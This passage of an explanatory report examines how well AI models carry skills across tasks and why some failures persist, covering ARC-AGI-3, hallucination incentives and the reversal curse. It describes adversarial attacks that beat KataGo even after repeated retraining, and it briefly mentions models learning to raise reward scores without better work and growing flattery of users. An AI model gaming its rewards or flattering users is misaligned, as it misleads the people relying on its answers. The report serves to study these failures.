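The Qwen models in these experiments improved most reliably at mathematics, after training on almost any reasoning task or even on conversation. They often improved at programming too. The evidence on whether training on mathematics helps with science is mixed. Yin and colleagues found no gain, while Huan and colleagues' larger model rose from 42.6 to 57.7 percent on a similar test. Training on mathematics improved performance on logic puzzles only a little once formatting was taken into account.

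Mathematics training improves conversation, but much less than conversation training does. Yin and colleagues measured how often another model preferred a trained model's answers to reference answers. Mathematics training raised this rate from 4.3 to 29.9 percent, compared with 61.2 percent for conversation training. General-Reasoner, a model of the same size trained on 46 times as many questions with checkable answers, scored about the same, at 30.3 percent. Adding more checkable problems is therefore unlikely to close the gap by itself.

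A model trained mainly on mathematics and code will probably improve most in those domains and in others that pretraining covers well. A company whose work depends on unusual internal rules or table formats can expect less improvement, because those tasks are probably more like zebra puzzles than algebra. The company may need a developer to train a model on similar tasks, or may need to do that training itself.

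These expectations are uncertain for the largest commercial models. Most of the experiments used a few thousand training problems and models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One of Yin and colleagues' training runs took about three hours on a single machine. A much larger model may have learned more skills in pretraining that later training could bring out. Commercial developers also rarely publish the mix of domains they train on, so outsiders cannot check whether the same pattern holds for their models.

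## Specialised systems facing new kinds of task

The training experiments tested whether a language model's skill in one domain carries over to another. A specialised system, such as a program that plays board games, may work on a new kind of task without changes, or its training method may work again when developers train a new system on new data.

### AlphaZero and Gato

DeepMind's AlphaZero method, from 2017, produced programs that beat the strongest specialised ones at chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. In each program, a neural network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win, and a search uses these estimates to look several moves ahead. The program starts with random play and learns from games against itself. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, calls the method's success at all three surprising because the games differ so much. Shogi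 has about 10⁷¹ possible positions and chess about 10⁴⁷, and nobody had found good hand-written rules for judging a position in Go.

DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, starting from scratch each time, so the chess network cannot play shogi. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions per second, while its opponent Stockfish examined 70 million. AlphaZero could win with so few because its network had learned which positions were worth examining, and that knowledge was specific to chess. The method also needs exact rules and a clear winner, which most office work lacks.

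Five years later, in *A Generalist Agent* (2022), Reed and colleagues at DeepMind trained a single network, Gato, on 604 tasks. They converted text, images, button presses and robot arm movements into sequences of tokens. Gato could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks.

Gato had practised all 604 tasks, so this breadth is not evidence of transfer. Its performance on tasks left out of its training is a better test. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), Gato needed further training on those tasks because examples of a new task were too long to fit in its prompt. After that training, it usually did better than a version trained on the new task alone, so its earlier experience had helped. The exception was the Atari game Boxing, where the single-task version did better than Gato and a program designed for the game did much better than both. Gato also did worse than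 specialist agents on the games and control tasks it had practised. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) concluded that it did not yet fully benefit from having everything in one network.

Later projects started with a model that already understood language and images. In *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents*, Szot and colleagues (2024) trained such a model on robot control, navigation, video games and computer use. It succeeded 83 percent of the time when controlling a simulated robot that had to find and pick up objects in scenes it had not seen before. It also beat a specialist that had access to the simulator's exact data. This is a good result under distribution shift, but picking up objects in a new room is still a familiar kind of task. *OmniActor* (2025) describes several similar systems that combine computer use with robot control.

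General models are now tested on robotics too. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly doubled the previous best score on one test, but the score alone cannot show whether the gain came from transfer or from training on robot data.

### A weakness that survived two rounds of repairs

KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program, called an adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary won by getting KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones and then surrounding and capturing the ring, rather than by playing Go well. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the group.

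More computation did not solve the problem, since the attack could still succeed when KataGo's search made 10 million visits to positions before each move. One of the researchers learned the attack and used it to beat several other superhuman programs without a computer's help. KataGo had learned mostly from games against itself, and such rings were probably too rare in those games for it to learn to defend them.

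KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. Tseng and colleagues then adapted the adversary to the retrained program (*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, 2024). The developers added positions from the new attacks as well, and the researchers adapted the adversary again.

| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Games won by the new adversary |
|---|---|---|
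| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The two win rates are not directly comparable, because the later version searched 16 times as much. Both are lower than the original adversary's win rate against the unrepaired program, so the extra training made KataGo harder to beat. But it did not remove the weakness, even though the developers knew what it was and had trained against it twice.

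The researchers had to adapt the adversary each time. If they had only replayed the original attack, they might have concluded that the problem was gone. Queen and Zou's retests reuse the original prompts, so they could miss a surviving weakness in the same way. But an adversary looks for the worst case, and ordinary opponents would rarely play like this. The newest KataGo version tested is from May 2024, so the results don't show how vulnerable KataGo is today.

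### Predicting orbits without the law of gravitation

A system can also do its own task almost perfectly without learning the principle that would help with related tasks. In the early 17th century Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits with a law that also applies to many other problems:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

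F is the gravitational force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a model that learns to predict orbits also learns this law. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the kind of neural network used in chatbots, to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how closely predictions match the true values, and 1 is a perfect match.)

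The researchers then tested whether the model could learn to calculate forces from a few examples, as it should if it had learned Newton's law in some form. They gave it the correct force for 1 percent of the points on orbits in our solar system, and it predicted the forces at the remaining points poorly.

To find out what the transformer was using instead of Newton's law, the researchers trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best described its answers. They repeated this for five different samples of solar systems and got a different wrong formula each time. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses and relative positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time. The search could therefore find the law when a model had used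 it, so the failure came from what the transformer had learned.

They found a similar problem with the board game Othello. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, so a model that keeps track of the board should treat those sequences alike. The researchers randomly labelled each board 0 or 1, trained the model on a few of these labels, and looked at its answers for other sequences. They scored how consistently the model gave the same answer for the same board and how well it told different boards apart. Both scores equal 1 for a perfect model and 0 for an uninformative one.

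| Transformer | Same board, same answer | Different boards told apart |
|---|---|---|
| No Othello training | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Trained to predict moves in Othello games | 0.703 | 0.624 |

Othello training did not help the transformer with the new task, although about 90 percent of its top moves were legal. It tended to confuse boards that allow the same legal moves, probably because predicting the next move had not required it to distinguish them. Of the five types of network in the study, those with a better balance of the two scores also learned other tasks about the board more easily, such as identifying which player has more pieces.

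*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the orbit model's failure to its design. The model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with nothing to indicate that tokens 3,500 and 3,501 are neighbouring positions. The researchers used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the model could see, and measured how accurately they could read the force and the shape of the ellipse from its internal activity.

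| Past positions visible | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A transformer can learn to represent gravitational force, but these researchers had to restrict its input to two positions, a choice they based on the form of Newton's equations. Models given more positions represented Kepler's ellipse instead, and their predictions were more accurate. A developer who chose the model with the smallest prediction error would therefore get one that represents the ellipse rather than the force.

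Liu and colleagues did not test whether their model could use the force on a new task, which Vafa and colleagues' model failed to do. The main models in both studies also learned only from simulated orbits. A chatbot's training text contains Newton's law many times, so the chatbot can state the law without having discovered it. The experiments are more relevant to fields where nobody has written down the underlying law yet.

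### Medical models and the general models they came from

A more practical question is whether extra training in a subject makes a language model better at it than the general model it came from. Jeong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* by comparing medical models with the models they were built from. Meditron-70B, for example, is Llama 2 70B with further training on clinical guidelines and medical research articles.

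Jeong and colleagues found that nearly all the medical language models they tested, and all the medical models that also read images, failed to improve consistently on the general ones. They chose the prompt separately for each model and checked whether the differences were statistically significant. They warn that skipping these steps can make medical training look more useful than it is. If testers write a prompt that suits the medical model and reuse it for the general one, some of the medical model's lead will come from the prompt.

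One likely reason for the result is that the general models' training data already included a lot of medical text, so training on more of it added little. Cheng and colleagues' results with logic puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data, support this explanation.

The models in this comparison are from 2024 or earlier. General models have improved greatly since then, but so have the base models used to build new medical ones, so the comparison doesn't show which kind would perform better today. A hospital choosing between two current models should test both on its own cases, using a prompt suited to each model.

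### ARC-AGI and a change of format

The ARC-AGI puzzles, which the ARC Prize Foundation publishes, come close to a natural experiment on general models. In version 1, from 2019, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. Version 2, from 2025, has the same format but harder rules. Version 3, from March 2026, also uses coloured grids and basic ideas such as objects and symmetry, but each task is a small video game without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the foundation scores each level:

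level score = (smaller of 1.15 and human actions / model's actions)²

A model that needs ten times as many actions as the human baseline gets 1 percent for the level. Later levels count for more, so finishing only the first level of a five-level game as efficiently as a person earns 6.7 percent.

AnotherWrapper's *ARC-AGI-1 Verified* lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 98 percent on ARC-AGI-1. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the preview version of the same model scored 0.37 percent, which the ARC Prize Foundation later revised to 0.40. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent. The models could barely get through the introductory levels, although at least two untrained people had completed every game.

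OpenAI's models then improved quickly on the foundation's private games. These are their scores with its standard harness:

| Model | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |

The next release after GPT-5.4 did not fix its failure, and GPT-5.6 Sol did only a little better. Most of the progress came in a single release, GPT-6 Astra, less than six months after version 3 came out.

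### How much of the gap came from the harness?

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on the same games with a different harness, called Provider Adapter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. Provider Adapter uses features the developer designed for its own model. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the conversation when it gets too long.

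OpenAI had argued in July that the standard test conditions understated its models' skill. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders write that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI uses the same settings in its own products, so the higher score is probably a better guide to the performance its customers get.

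The harness affected GPT-6 Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the model scored 96.7 percent with Provider Adapter and reasoning set to "none", 34 points more than with the standard harness at maximum effort. TNW also admits that its own coverage had compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard harness.

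GPT-6 Astra still scores much higher than GPT-5.6 Sol when both use the same kind of harness. With the standard harness, its score was 55 points higher. With reasoning kept and old messages summarised, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 percent, even though GPT-5.6 Sol had played the easier public games. The harness accounts for much of the difference between 62.7 and 99.9 percent, but not for the improvement between the two models.

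François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, told The Decoder (*OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*) that different settings for different providers create "a potential parity issue". He accepts them as long as the settings and costs are clearly reported.

A harness made for particular games is less informative. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games and then tested the harnesses on the others. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. The model could play some games once people had supplied a suitable strategy, but that strategy did not work for every game.

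### Tied to a format, or solved within six months?

By November 2026, models from three developers had scored above 97 percent on version 3, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. The July score in the table comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 98.5% | 97.5% |
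| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 98.5% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 98.5% | 100% |

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent, compared with 70.3 percent using the standard harness. The other high scores from October and November may also depend on provider-specific settings.

Like the launch scores, results from eight months later support the case that skill is tied to a format. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, is two points behind Claude Fable 5.2 on version 1 and 95 points behind on version 3, so it is excellent at the grid puzzles but nearly helpless in the games.

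The foundation also suspects that developers trained their models, deliberately or not, on huge numbers of tasks similar to versions 1 and 2. In one test, Gemini 3 correctly used ARC's numbering of colours, in which 3 stands for green, although the prompt mentioned neither the numbering nor ARC. This is good evidence that the model was trained on ARC material, but not that it had memorised the private puzzles. In the launch paper, the foundation argued that reasoning models do well only where they have enough knowledge of a subject and exact feedback on their answers.

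The later scores could have the same cause. Developers had 25 public games to study and could have generated many more for training. The private games were designed to differ from the public ones, which makes it harder to raise scores this way, but outsiders cannot rule it out because they cannot inspect the training data.

The case for a general improvement rests partly on how GPT-6 Astra played. With Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, so it was not winning by trying everything. It wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games in its own compact notation and used them to plan. The foundation had expected models to need many more actions than people even when they won. It now calls the model "meaningful progress towards generalization", though not artificial general intelligence. Bigio and Sanders also cite an example from outside the benchmark,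 Mollick's demonstration that GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which was released after the model's training data ended. One win is weak evidence, and the model had probably read about the game's predecessor.

The two readings concern different questions. Skill at version 1 did not carry over to version 3, so a high score in one format was a poor reason to expect success in another. But the best models closed the gap within six months, which makes their failure in March weak evidence of a lasting limit. Both conclusions apply to games with fixed rules and a definite goal, as the foundation cautions. A new test in an unfamiliar format would help distinguish targeted training from general skill, especially if the foundation ran it on models released before anyone had seen the format.

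## Why some failures last through several generations

The best scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost zero to almost 100 percent within six months, while the reversal curse has only weakened since researchers described it in 2023. There are several explanations for why some failures last so much longer than others. Each implies something about the next release that can be checked, but different explanations often predict the same outcome, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right. Experiments that change only the suspected cause are better evidence.

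### Scoring that rewards guessing

For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. The researchers, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that models hallucinate because pretraining makes some errors almost unavoidable, and later training and testing reward guessing instead of abstaining.

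Their argument about pretraining starts from the idea that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Suppose there are V valid statements and E plausible but false ones. Any language model can then serve as a classifier that accepts a statement if the model would produce it with a probability above 1/E. The test for this classifier is half valid statements from the training text and half false ones picked at random. Kalai and colleagues prove that

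error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model produces a false statement. δ is the difference between the share of the training text above the 1/E cut-off and the share of the model's output above it. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the classifier gets 10 percent of the test wrong and the last two terms are close to zero, at least about 20 percent of the model's statements are false.

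The factor of 2 comes from adding up the classifier's two kinds of mistake. Suppose it accepts a share s of the false statements. Each of these s × E statements has a probability above 1/E, so together they make up at least a share s of the model's output. Suppose it also rejects a share m of the valid text. If δ is zero, the same share m of the model's output consists of statements with a probability of at most 1/E. At most V of these statements are valid, so they account for at most V/E of the output, and the remaining m − V/E or more is false. Adding the two shares of false output gives an error rate of at least s + m − V/E. Each kind of statement makes up half the test, so s + m is twice the misclassification rate.

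Birthdays are hard for models because they follow no pattern that a model could learn. The error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, so if that share is 20 percent, a model should get at least roughly 20 percent wrong. Models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, because the training text repeats it many times. A new model trained on more text will know more birthdays, but it will still have seen some people's birthdays only once.

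The proof covers only models straight out of pretraining. Hallucination is not inevitable, since a program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. *Innovation* (2026) points out a limit of the earlier framework on which the proof builds, which counts something as a fact only if the source of the training documents could contain it. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would "hallucinate" if it stated a truth that Wikipedia leaves out. The 2025 proof avoids this problem by starting from a given set of valid statements.

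The second stage concerns tests. Right-or-wrong scoring gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an abstention, so even a guess with a 1 percent chance of being right is worth making. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each error. A model that is right with probability p can then expect

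p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. Here are the results for a model that is 60 percent sure:

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score if it answers | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong scoring) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

(The paper gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

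Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench, gave no credit for "I don't know". They doubt that adding a few hallucination tests will help while the main benchmarks stay the same. They contrast hallucination with chatbots' habit of beginning too many answers with "Certainly", which one test can fix because dropping the word does not lower scores on other benchmarks. A model that learns to abstain, however, loses points on almost all of them. Adding a search tool does not remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than "I don't know" when the search finds nothing.

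If Kalai and colleagues are right, a new model will answer more questions correctly than the last one but keep guessing when it lacks the answer. GPT-5.5 fits this pattern well. It set a record for accuracy on AA-Omniscience but usually guessed when it lacked the answer. Gemini 4 Argon rarely guesses, which shows that a developer can break the pattern. Scoring may have helped, since the net score on AA-Omniscience uses the penalty for t = 0.5, but nobody outside Google can tell what changed the model's behaviour. Kalai and colleagues proved the lower bound. They also argued for their claim about scoring, but did not test it by training copies of one model under different scoring rules.

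### Answers that nobody can check cheaply

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs a program that can check answers, so it doesn't work for a business plan or a eulogy. For these, developers have to rely on human raters or a reward model. Both are less exact than a program, and the model may learn to get higher scores without doing better work. If this explanation is right, the next release should improve more at arithmetic than at matters of taste.

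Queen and Zou's retests fit this pattern, since most of the mistakes that newer models no longer make are on tasks with a checkable answer. Relevance judging, or rating how well a document answers a search query, is another example. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compares successive releases from several model families and finds no consistent improvement. With one of the two prompting methods, Google's Gemini Flash gave exactly the right rating 42.7 percent of the time in version 2.5 and 48.3 percent in version 3.6, then got worse in versions 3.7 and 3.8. Some other families improved fairly steadily.

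This is good evidence that a weakness can last through several releases, but it does not show why. People also disagree about relevance, so part of the remaining error may come from the ratings. And AI models have improved quickly at some work that is not easy to check, such as the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

The lack of an easy way to check answers therefore probably slows improvement without preventing it. This explanation for lasting failures is still a conjecture. Researchers could test it by training copies of a model on the same tasks, using exact checks for one copy and only human preferences for another.

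### Rare or unwritten knowledge

A model cannot learn from text that doesn't exist, and it learns little from text that is very rare. Cheng and colleagues gave this as the reason training in other domains barely helps with logic puzzles. A company's unwritten rules are a more extreme case because no text records them.

In *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that missing knowledge caused some AI failures in programming. They gave Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, three times each. Of the 900 attempts, 243 failed. The researchers compared the failed solutions with those of human developers, read the models' logs, and recorded the earliest mistake that led to each failure.

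| Stage of the failure | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the problem | 71 | 29% |
| Finding all the code to change | 17 | 7% |
| Working out a solution | 90 | 37% |
| Making the edit | 4 | 2% |
| Passing the official tests | 61 | 25% |

In 44 cases, the model misread the problem or lacked specialist knowledge. One task concerned HEAD requests, which fetch information about a web page without the page itself. Gemini's solution removed the page but could still send a header stating the wrong length. The human developers knew to remove that header too.

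Jiang and colleagues found that better prompts could not make up for this kind of missing knowledge. They recommend letting models look up official documentation. The rule about headers is in a public standard, so looking it up could plausibly have helped, as web search did with the medical questions in HalluHard.

A new release should therefore help if its developer has added the relevant text or the product can now search for it, but not with a rule that only three people in an accounts department know. The evidence is uneven. Kalai and colleagues' proof applies to rare facts if its assumptions hold, but Jiang and colleagues put misreadings and missing knowledge in one category, so their count cannot show how many failures more data would prevent.

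### The reversal curse

Some failures seem to come from the way models learn. A model trained to predict the next token learns to continue "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of" with the title of his work. Nothing in that training rewards it for producing his name after the title. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 each of their invented facts in 30 different wordings, with these results:

| Order in the training text | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order |
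|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Larger models did no better at recalling facts in reverse, and neither did models trained on more text or on examples of other facts stated in both orders. But models could easily reverse a fact that appeared in their prompt, so they were able to make the inference. In a test of facts about real people, GPT-4 could name a parent for 79 percent of celebrities. When given the parent from each of those pairs, it named the celebrity for only 33 percent of them, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. That test is less conclusive, because GPT-4's developers may have trained it to withhold information about individuals. All these models date from 2023 or earlier.

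Other researchers then varied the suspected cause, the training objective. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compares Llama with GLM, which was trained with a different objective. GLM scored about 80 percent on a reversal test and Llama scored zero. The two models also differ in other ways, so it is more convincing that Llama's own score rose by about 70 points when the researchers trained it with a method designed to avoid the problem.

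In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) kept the usual training objective but changed the text. They trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names and other chosen phrases intact. With the same compute, these models did far better than ordinary ones on reversal tasks. The reversal curse is therefore the best-demonstrated case of a failure that comes from the training method.

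Golovneva and colleagues also explain why more text is not enough. Under Zipf's law, a few items in any large body of text appear very often and most appear rarely. A famous fact will eventually appear in both directions, but a rare one may only ever appear in one. The curse should therefore fade for well-known facts and persist for obscure ones, which is compatible with the "weakened" verdict in the retests.

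Reasoning before answering may have contributed too. A model might, for instance, list likely candidates and check each one in the direction it learned.

### Two-step lookups and letter counting

To answer where a film's director was born, a model must know who directed the film and where that person was born. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* reports that models that know both facts often fail to combine them, and do worse when a question involves more steps or includes irrelevant information. The survey attributes this to an inability to plan the whole answer, but elsewhere it lists failures of composition among those whose root causes researchers do not fully understand.

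Writing out the steps helps because the director's name is then in the model's input when it retrieves the birthplace. Some researchers have traced errors to particular components in a model's middle layers and then edited those components. In Queen and Zou's retests, this failure had weakened but still occurred.

Models miscount letters for a simpler reason, which is that they read tokens instead of letters. "DEEPSEEK", for example, may be split into D, EEP, SEE and K. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds the word contains, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Models from two other developers did similarly badly, with answers as high as 7. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one.

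Comparing two models gives weaker evidence than changing one thing in a single model. But R1's written reasoning shows how it got around the problem, even though its input was still tokens.

### How much to blame on the transformer

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* attributes many weaknesses to the transformer and to training models to predict the next token. It suggests, for example, that a transformer's attention is spread too thinly on complex tasks, and that models trained only on text lack the experience of the physical world that people learn from.

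The example of counting shows why such causes shouldn't be assumed to be permanent. The survey, published in February 2026, calls robust counting "elusive" even for reasoning models and recommends changing the architecture. By September, Queen and Zou had classed miscounting letters as an expired failure. GPT-3's developers had made a similar mistake about Word in Context.

One reason for the difference is that much of the survey's evidence is old. Its examples of the state of the art in physics are o1 and o3-mini. On tests of understanding other people's beliefs, it already describes progress from GPT-3, which mostly failed, to o1-mini, which passed many standard tests but did worse when the wording changed. Studies of AI often rely on old models. Axios cites one on the ethics of AI therapy that used GPT-3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Haiku.

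In Live Science's *Not how you build a digital mind*, Peiyang Song, who co-wrote the survey, says that scaling alone is unlikely to fix every reasoning failure, but that language models are "clearly part of the AGI picture". Letter counting supports the first point, because it improved through reasoning and not just size. In the same article, Federico Nanni of the Alan Turing Institute dismisses written-out reasoning as "a trick" and says researchers have basically found the limits of transformers. But written-out reasoning has removed failures that people had blamed on the architecture.

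A failure can therefore disappear even though its structural cause remains, if the model has a way around that cause, such as reasoning before it answers. Some applications need an immediate answer and leave no time for reasoning, so their users may still see failures that have disappeared elsewhere.

### Trade-offs in post-training

Post-training can improve one quality while worsening another. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* argues that this amplifies biases because the raters are biased themselves. A bias fixed in one setting also tends to return when the context changes.

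GPT-4 is an early example of a trade-off. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers closely matched how often those answers were right, but the match was worse afterwards, according to OpenAI results that Kalai and colleagues reprint.

Jiang and colleagues suspect a similar trade-off between obedience and good judgement. In 27 of the 243 failures, a model followed a misleading hint. One bug report concerned a chart for evaluating classifiers. The chart has to start from a threshold higher than any score. The user who reported the bug suggested capping the threshold at 1, and Gemini based its code on that idea. The human developers ignored the suggestion and set the threshold to infinity. Jiang and colleagues attribute such errors to training that makes models too eager to comply, but they did not test this by changing the training.

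For the trade-off between warmth and accuracy, Ibrahim and colleagues' training experiments provide stronger evidence.

When a failure comes from a trade-off, a new release may keep it or make it worse, because the developer is still pursuing the quality that causes it. For example, models have become more likely to praise whatever the user prefers. But they have mostly stopped abandoning correct answers when challenged, and Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models are better calibrated. Developers can apparently make a trade-off less severe by training for both qualities and measuring both.

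### Errors that models share

Suppose models from two developers each get 20 percent of questions wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on 4 percent of the questions, and a company that uses one model to check the other could catch up to 80 percent of the first model's mistakes. If they fail on exactly the same questions, checking catches none of the mistakes, and switching developers doesn't help.

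Some overlap in the questions that models get wrong is normal, because some questions are hard for all of them. A stricter test is whether two models give the same wrong answer. If two models both miss a four-option question and choose at random among the three wrong options, they will agree a third of the time on average. More frequent agreement suggests a shared cause, such as similar training text.

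The three models in Jiang and colleagues' study failed in similar ways. About 25 percent of each model's failures occurred at the testing stage, and each model followed a misleading hint nine times. These totals do not prove that the models failed the same tasks, but in some cases they did. One task required adding an option to every type of database rule in a large project. The models changed the main files but missed the same rule, which was in a separate folder for one kind of database.

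Much of the similarity at the testing stage comes from the benchmark. In 40 of the 61 failures at this stage, the official tests rejected a solution that appeared to work. The other 21 were real errors, such as a repair that broke something else. The models also differed, with mistakes in working out a solution making up 31 percent of Claude's failures and 42 percent of Gemini's.

If errors have a common source, new models from any developer should repeat them until that source changes. The study cannot test this because it covers only one generation of three models on one benchmark. Many errors are also not shared across models. On AA-Omniscience, hallucination rates have differed so much between developers that switching models could help more than waiting for an upgrade.

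### Missing information and access

Some failures have little to do with the model. If someone asks about "phones" and means landlines, a model that answers about mobile phones has made a reasonable guess. Kalai and colleagues use this example to show that a prompt may not contain enough information to give the right answer, or even to judge one.

Jiang and colleagues tested the effect of missing information by adding it. In one task, the bug report mentioned only one type of error, but hidden tests required the program to handle a second. The models consistently failed until the researchers added a warning that bug reports can be incomplete and that hidden tests often go beyond them. With the warning, all the models passed. In another task, the tests rejected a number stored as text, although the resulting web page was identical. Gemini failed every time without a warning about data types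 and passed every time with one.

These experiments changed only the prompt, so missing information must have caused the failures. But the researchers wrote the warnings knowing what the tests required, and they present these warnings as a way to diagnose failures, not as a method for everyday use. Their detailed results also cover only a few tasks.

A missing tool or setting can have the same effect, as GPT-5.6 Sol's results with different harnesses on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Waiting for a new model is a poor remedy, because the new model will lack the same information and have to guess it. A user can find out sooner whether this is the problem by giving the current model the missing document or access and running the task again.

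### Causes and remedies

Many failures have more than one cause. A model can invent a citation because the fact is rare, the model tends to guess and it has no search tool. Removing any one of these causes may make invented citations less common.

| Cause | Evidence | What would remove it | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring that rewards guessing | Argument, without a training experiment | Penalties for errors in the main benchmarks | GPT-5.5 still guessed often; some later models rarely do |
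| No cheap check of the answer | Conjecture | Reliable scoring of judgement and taste | Many such failures persist, but freelance work improved quickly |
| Rare or unwritten knowledge | Proof for rare facts; otherwise mostly conjecture | More relevant text, or access to documents | Search helps where the knowledge exists in writing |
| Learning facts in one direction | Experiments | Training in both directions | Reversal curse weakened |
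| Two-step lookups without written steps | Partly explained | Reasoning before answering | Weakened |
| Tokens that hide letters | Comparison of two models | Spelling words out | Letter counting expired |
| Trade-offs in post-training | Experiments for warmth; conjecture for misleading hints | Training for both qualities and measuring both | Flattery grew; giving up correct answers expired |
| Errors shared across developers | Similar failures in one study; causes mostly unknown | Depends on the shared source | Too little evidence across generations |
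| Missing information or access | Experiments on a few tasks | Supplying what is missing | Fixed in the reported examples without a new model |

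## Forecasts of what the next model would fix

The best-known forecasts about an upcoming model concerned GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had expected a large improvement, while some sceptics had expected a small one. Both predictions can now be checked, although few of the forecasters named a specific failure and a date.

### What Altman expected of GPT-5

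In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, an interview that Fortune (2024) covered in March, Altman said he expected the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 to be as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He also thought the problem of made-up facts would get "a lot better with upcoming versions", but he did not expect OpenAI to solve it that year.

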